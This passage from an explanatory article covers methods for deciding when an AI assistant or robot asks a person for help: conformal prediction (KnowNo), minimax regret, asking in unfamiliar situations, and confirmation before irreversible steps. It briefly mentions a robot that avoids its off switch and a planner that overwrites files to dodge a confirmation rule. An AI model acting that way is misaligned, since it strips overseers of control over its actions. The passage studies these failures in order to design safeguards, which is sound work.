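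Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed that the robot obey every order for an initial period while it tests how well its model predicts the person's orders. If the model predicts badly, the robot keeps obeying from then on. Carey describes a robot that would pass this check and still do harm, because it records a good action and a bad one as the same action. A kitchen robot might confuse sugar with salt, for example, and record adding either one as "add the white powder". It would predict every order correctly during the trial period, then put salt in the pies.

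### Asking when more than one option survives

The remaining safeguards change the rule for asking, so that it depends less on the robot's own probabilities. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases in which someone knows the right answer. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use it in KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model:

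1. Collect example scenarios (400 in the experiments) and label the right next step in each.
2. Have the model write four options for each scenario, add "an option not listed here" as a fifth, and record the probability that the model gives to the right one.
3. Set a threshold that the right option reaches in the desired share of examples, such as 85%.
4. In a new scenario, keep every option that reaches the threshold. If only one remains, carry it out. Otherwise, show the person the options that remain and ask her to choose.

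To set the threshold, KnowNo gives each of the N examples a score of 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the right option. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes q, the score in position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the failure rate the user will accept. The threshold is 1 − q. With 400 examples and ε at 0.15, q is the 341st score. If that score were 0.75, the threshold would be 0.25. If the model then gave apple a probability of 0.5, blueberry 0.3 and cherry 0.2, the robot would ask Alice whether she wants apple or blueberry, and she would have to stop it if she wanted cherry.

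The method is guaranteed to keep the right option with a probability of at least 1 − ε, however poor the model's probabilities are. If the model often gives a wrong option most of the probability, the right options in the examples have low probabilities, so the threshold falls, the method keeps more options and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two letters on the list regardless of content, the robot still chose the right plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%. But it needed help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% for a better model, Google's PaLM-2L.

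The guarantee has several conditions:

- New scenarios must come from the same distribution as the examples. If Alice's tastes change, the old threshold may be wrong.
- She must choose correctly when the right option is in front of her, so a polite "apple" would break the guarantee.
- The robot must perceive the scene correctly and be able to carry out the plan. In a kitchen test with a real robot, it chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks.

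It is also an average over all scenarios. A robot that is right 85% of the time could meet it while getting every almond allergy wrong, because the average gives missing an allergy the same weight as choosing a disappointing filling.

How often KnowNo needs help depends on how ambiguous the tasks are. In the kitchen test, it asked for help in 67% of scenarios, which raised the share of correct plans from 62% to 87%. A simpler method, which kept adding options until their probabilities reached a fixed total, needed help in 81% of scenarios to do as well. When a robot arm had to sort several foods according to someone's preferences, KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. It completed 74% of the trials, compared with 38% without help.

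### Guarding against the worst candidate

Minimax regret ignores the probabilities. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier use it to decide when to stop asking. The assistant asks about the reward until the largest regret its best policy could have, under any reward still possible, falls to an acceptable level. The minimax-regret policies came much closer to the best possible reward than those chosen by maximin, which picks the policy with the highest guaranteed reward.

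In the pie example, the largest regret of baking an apple pie is 8 whether the robot puts the probability of apple at 0.5 or 0.99, so overconfidence does no harm. But if Alice does want apple 99% of the time, a robot that accepts a regret of no more than 5 will still ask every time. Over 100 pies, its questions would subtract 100 from the reward to prevent one wrong pie, which would have subtracted 8. If she wants rhubarb, the rule gives no protection, because rhubarb isn't among the rewards the robot considers possible.

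*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) applies the idea to side effects. In its example, a robot has to turn off a switch in a building with a carpet, boxes and doors that the person may not want it to disturb. The robot starts from the best plan that changes nothing without permission, then picks the question about permissions that leaves the smallest worst-case regret.

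A robot that follows this method will not move a box unless someone has allowed it, however sure it is that nobody would mind. This assumes that the robot has a complete list of the things it might disturb and can predict the effects of its actions. The method also needs a safe plan to start from. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by the same researchers, considers a robot that has no such plan because every route to the switch disturbs something. The robot tries to find a safe plan, or prove that there is none, with as few questions as possible on average.

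### Asking in unfamiliar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how often an agent has to ask for help if some mistakes are irreparable. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes this probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of getting through all T steps. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own.

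Their first result is that, without further assumptions, if the share of steps at which the agent asks falls towards zero as T grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that in the worst case it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Small risks are enough, since an agent that takes a 0.1% risk of catastrophe at each step has less than a 0.01% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one.

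They then prove that both the regret and the share of steps with a question can fall to zero if three conditions hold:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy from a class of policies that the agent knows.
- The class is simple enough to learn. Either it has a finite Littlestone dimension, or it has a finite VC dimension and the situations come from distributions that are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of action the class can produce.
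- Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what she would do now. The difference in safety is at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization.

The abstract shortens this to the claim that an agent can learn any such class despite catastrophic risk if it can ask for help. It omits the third condition, but Plaut and colleagues prove that their problem is impossible to solve in general without that condition.

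Their algorithm asks at random from time to time. It also asks before taking an action if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which it asked and the mentor took that action. So it needs no probabilities for what the mentor wants, but it needs a good measure of the distance between situations. Suppose Alice once told the robot to serve a pie to a guest with a nut allergy, and today's pie looks the same but has almonds in the crust. If the measure ignores ingredients, the robot will treat the situation as familiar and serve the pie.

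The agent's rate of asking questions can also fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the upper limit on the number of questions in T steps grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For the limit on the rate to halve, the agent needs 64 times as many steps when n = 1 and about 4 trillion times as many when n = 10. A real agent might ask far less often than these limits allow.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, improve the exponent to (2n+1)/(2n+2), which reduces those figures to 16 and about 4 million. They also extend the result to agents that have to earn reward as well as avoid disaster, in an environment where actions can have permanent effects. The agent's average reward is guaranteed to approach the mentor's, so the guarantee is weaker when the mentor performs poorly.

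### Confirming steps that the assistant cannot undo

A simpler safeguard is a fixed rule, like those users could set for Friday, that requires the robot to get the person's confirmation before any irreversible step. The rule doesn't depend on the robot's model of her, but someone has to know which steps are irreversible. An agent can learn some of this from experience. Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe work by Grinsztajn and colleagues in which an agent that always sees one state before another infers that it cannot return from the second to the first.

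Carey's example of the robot that avoids its off switch applies here too. If a software agent needs confirmation to delete a file but not to overwrite it, a planner that counts each confirmation as a loss has an incentive to overwrite the file. The list of what needs confirmation therefore has to cover effects, such as losing a file's contents, as well as commands.

The rule also works only if the person reads what she is confirming. If the robot asks ten times a day and she approves everything without looking, the rule interrupts her without protecting her from mistakes.

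### The price in questions

Suppose the robot bakes 100 pies and each time gives a probability of 0.95 to one filling and 0.025 to each of the other two. A wrong pie loses 8, a question or confirmation loses 1, and Alice always names the right filling when the robot contacts her. The table compares the total loss if 0.95 is accurate for every pie with the total loss if the right probability is 0.5 for 20 of them.

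| Rule for asking | Loss if 0.95 is accurate | Loss if it is too high for 20 pies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value, trusting the 0.95 | 40 | 112 |
| Conformal prediction with a 90% target | 40 | 100 |
| Minimax regret, accepting at most 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Confirmation before every pie | 100 | 100 |
| Expected value, knowing which 20 are doubtful | 40 | 52 |

Conformal prediction does well in the first column because the robot asks only if the examples show that it is overconfident. In the second column, the favourite filling is right for 86% of the pies, so the threshold drops and the robot asks about all 100. With a target of 85%, it would ask about none of them and lose 112. The user therefore has to consider the loss from a mistake when choosing the target, whereas the expected-value rule takes that loss into account automatically.

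The last row shows that finding out when the belief is unreliable is better still. No general rule for asking can do this if the robot's probabilities look the same for every pie. The robot needs some other clue, such as having made most of its past mistakes when guests were coming.

With only 8 at stake, the safeguards save little. If a mistake would lose 100, a robot using the expected-value rule asks whenever it thinks the chance of a mistake is above 1%, so moderate overconfidence does no harm. But a robot that is 99.5% sure when it should be 95% sure expects to lose 0.5 by acting, so it doesn't ask, and it actually loses 5 on average. If it had to ask for confirmation at that step, it would lose 1 instead. If only a few steps in a task could lose that much, the robot can always ask for confirmation at those and use the expected-value rule for the rest.
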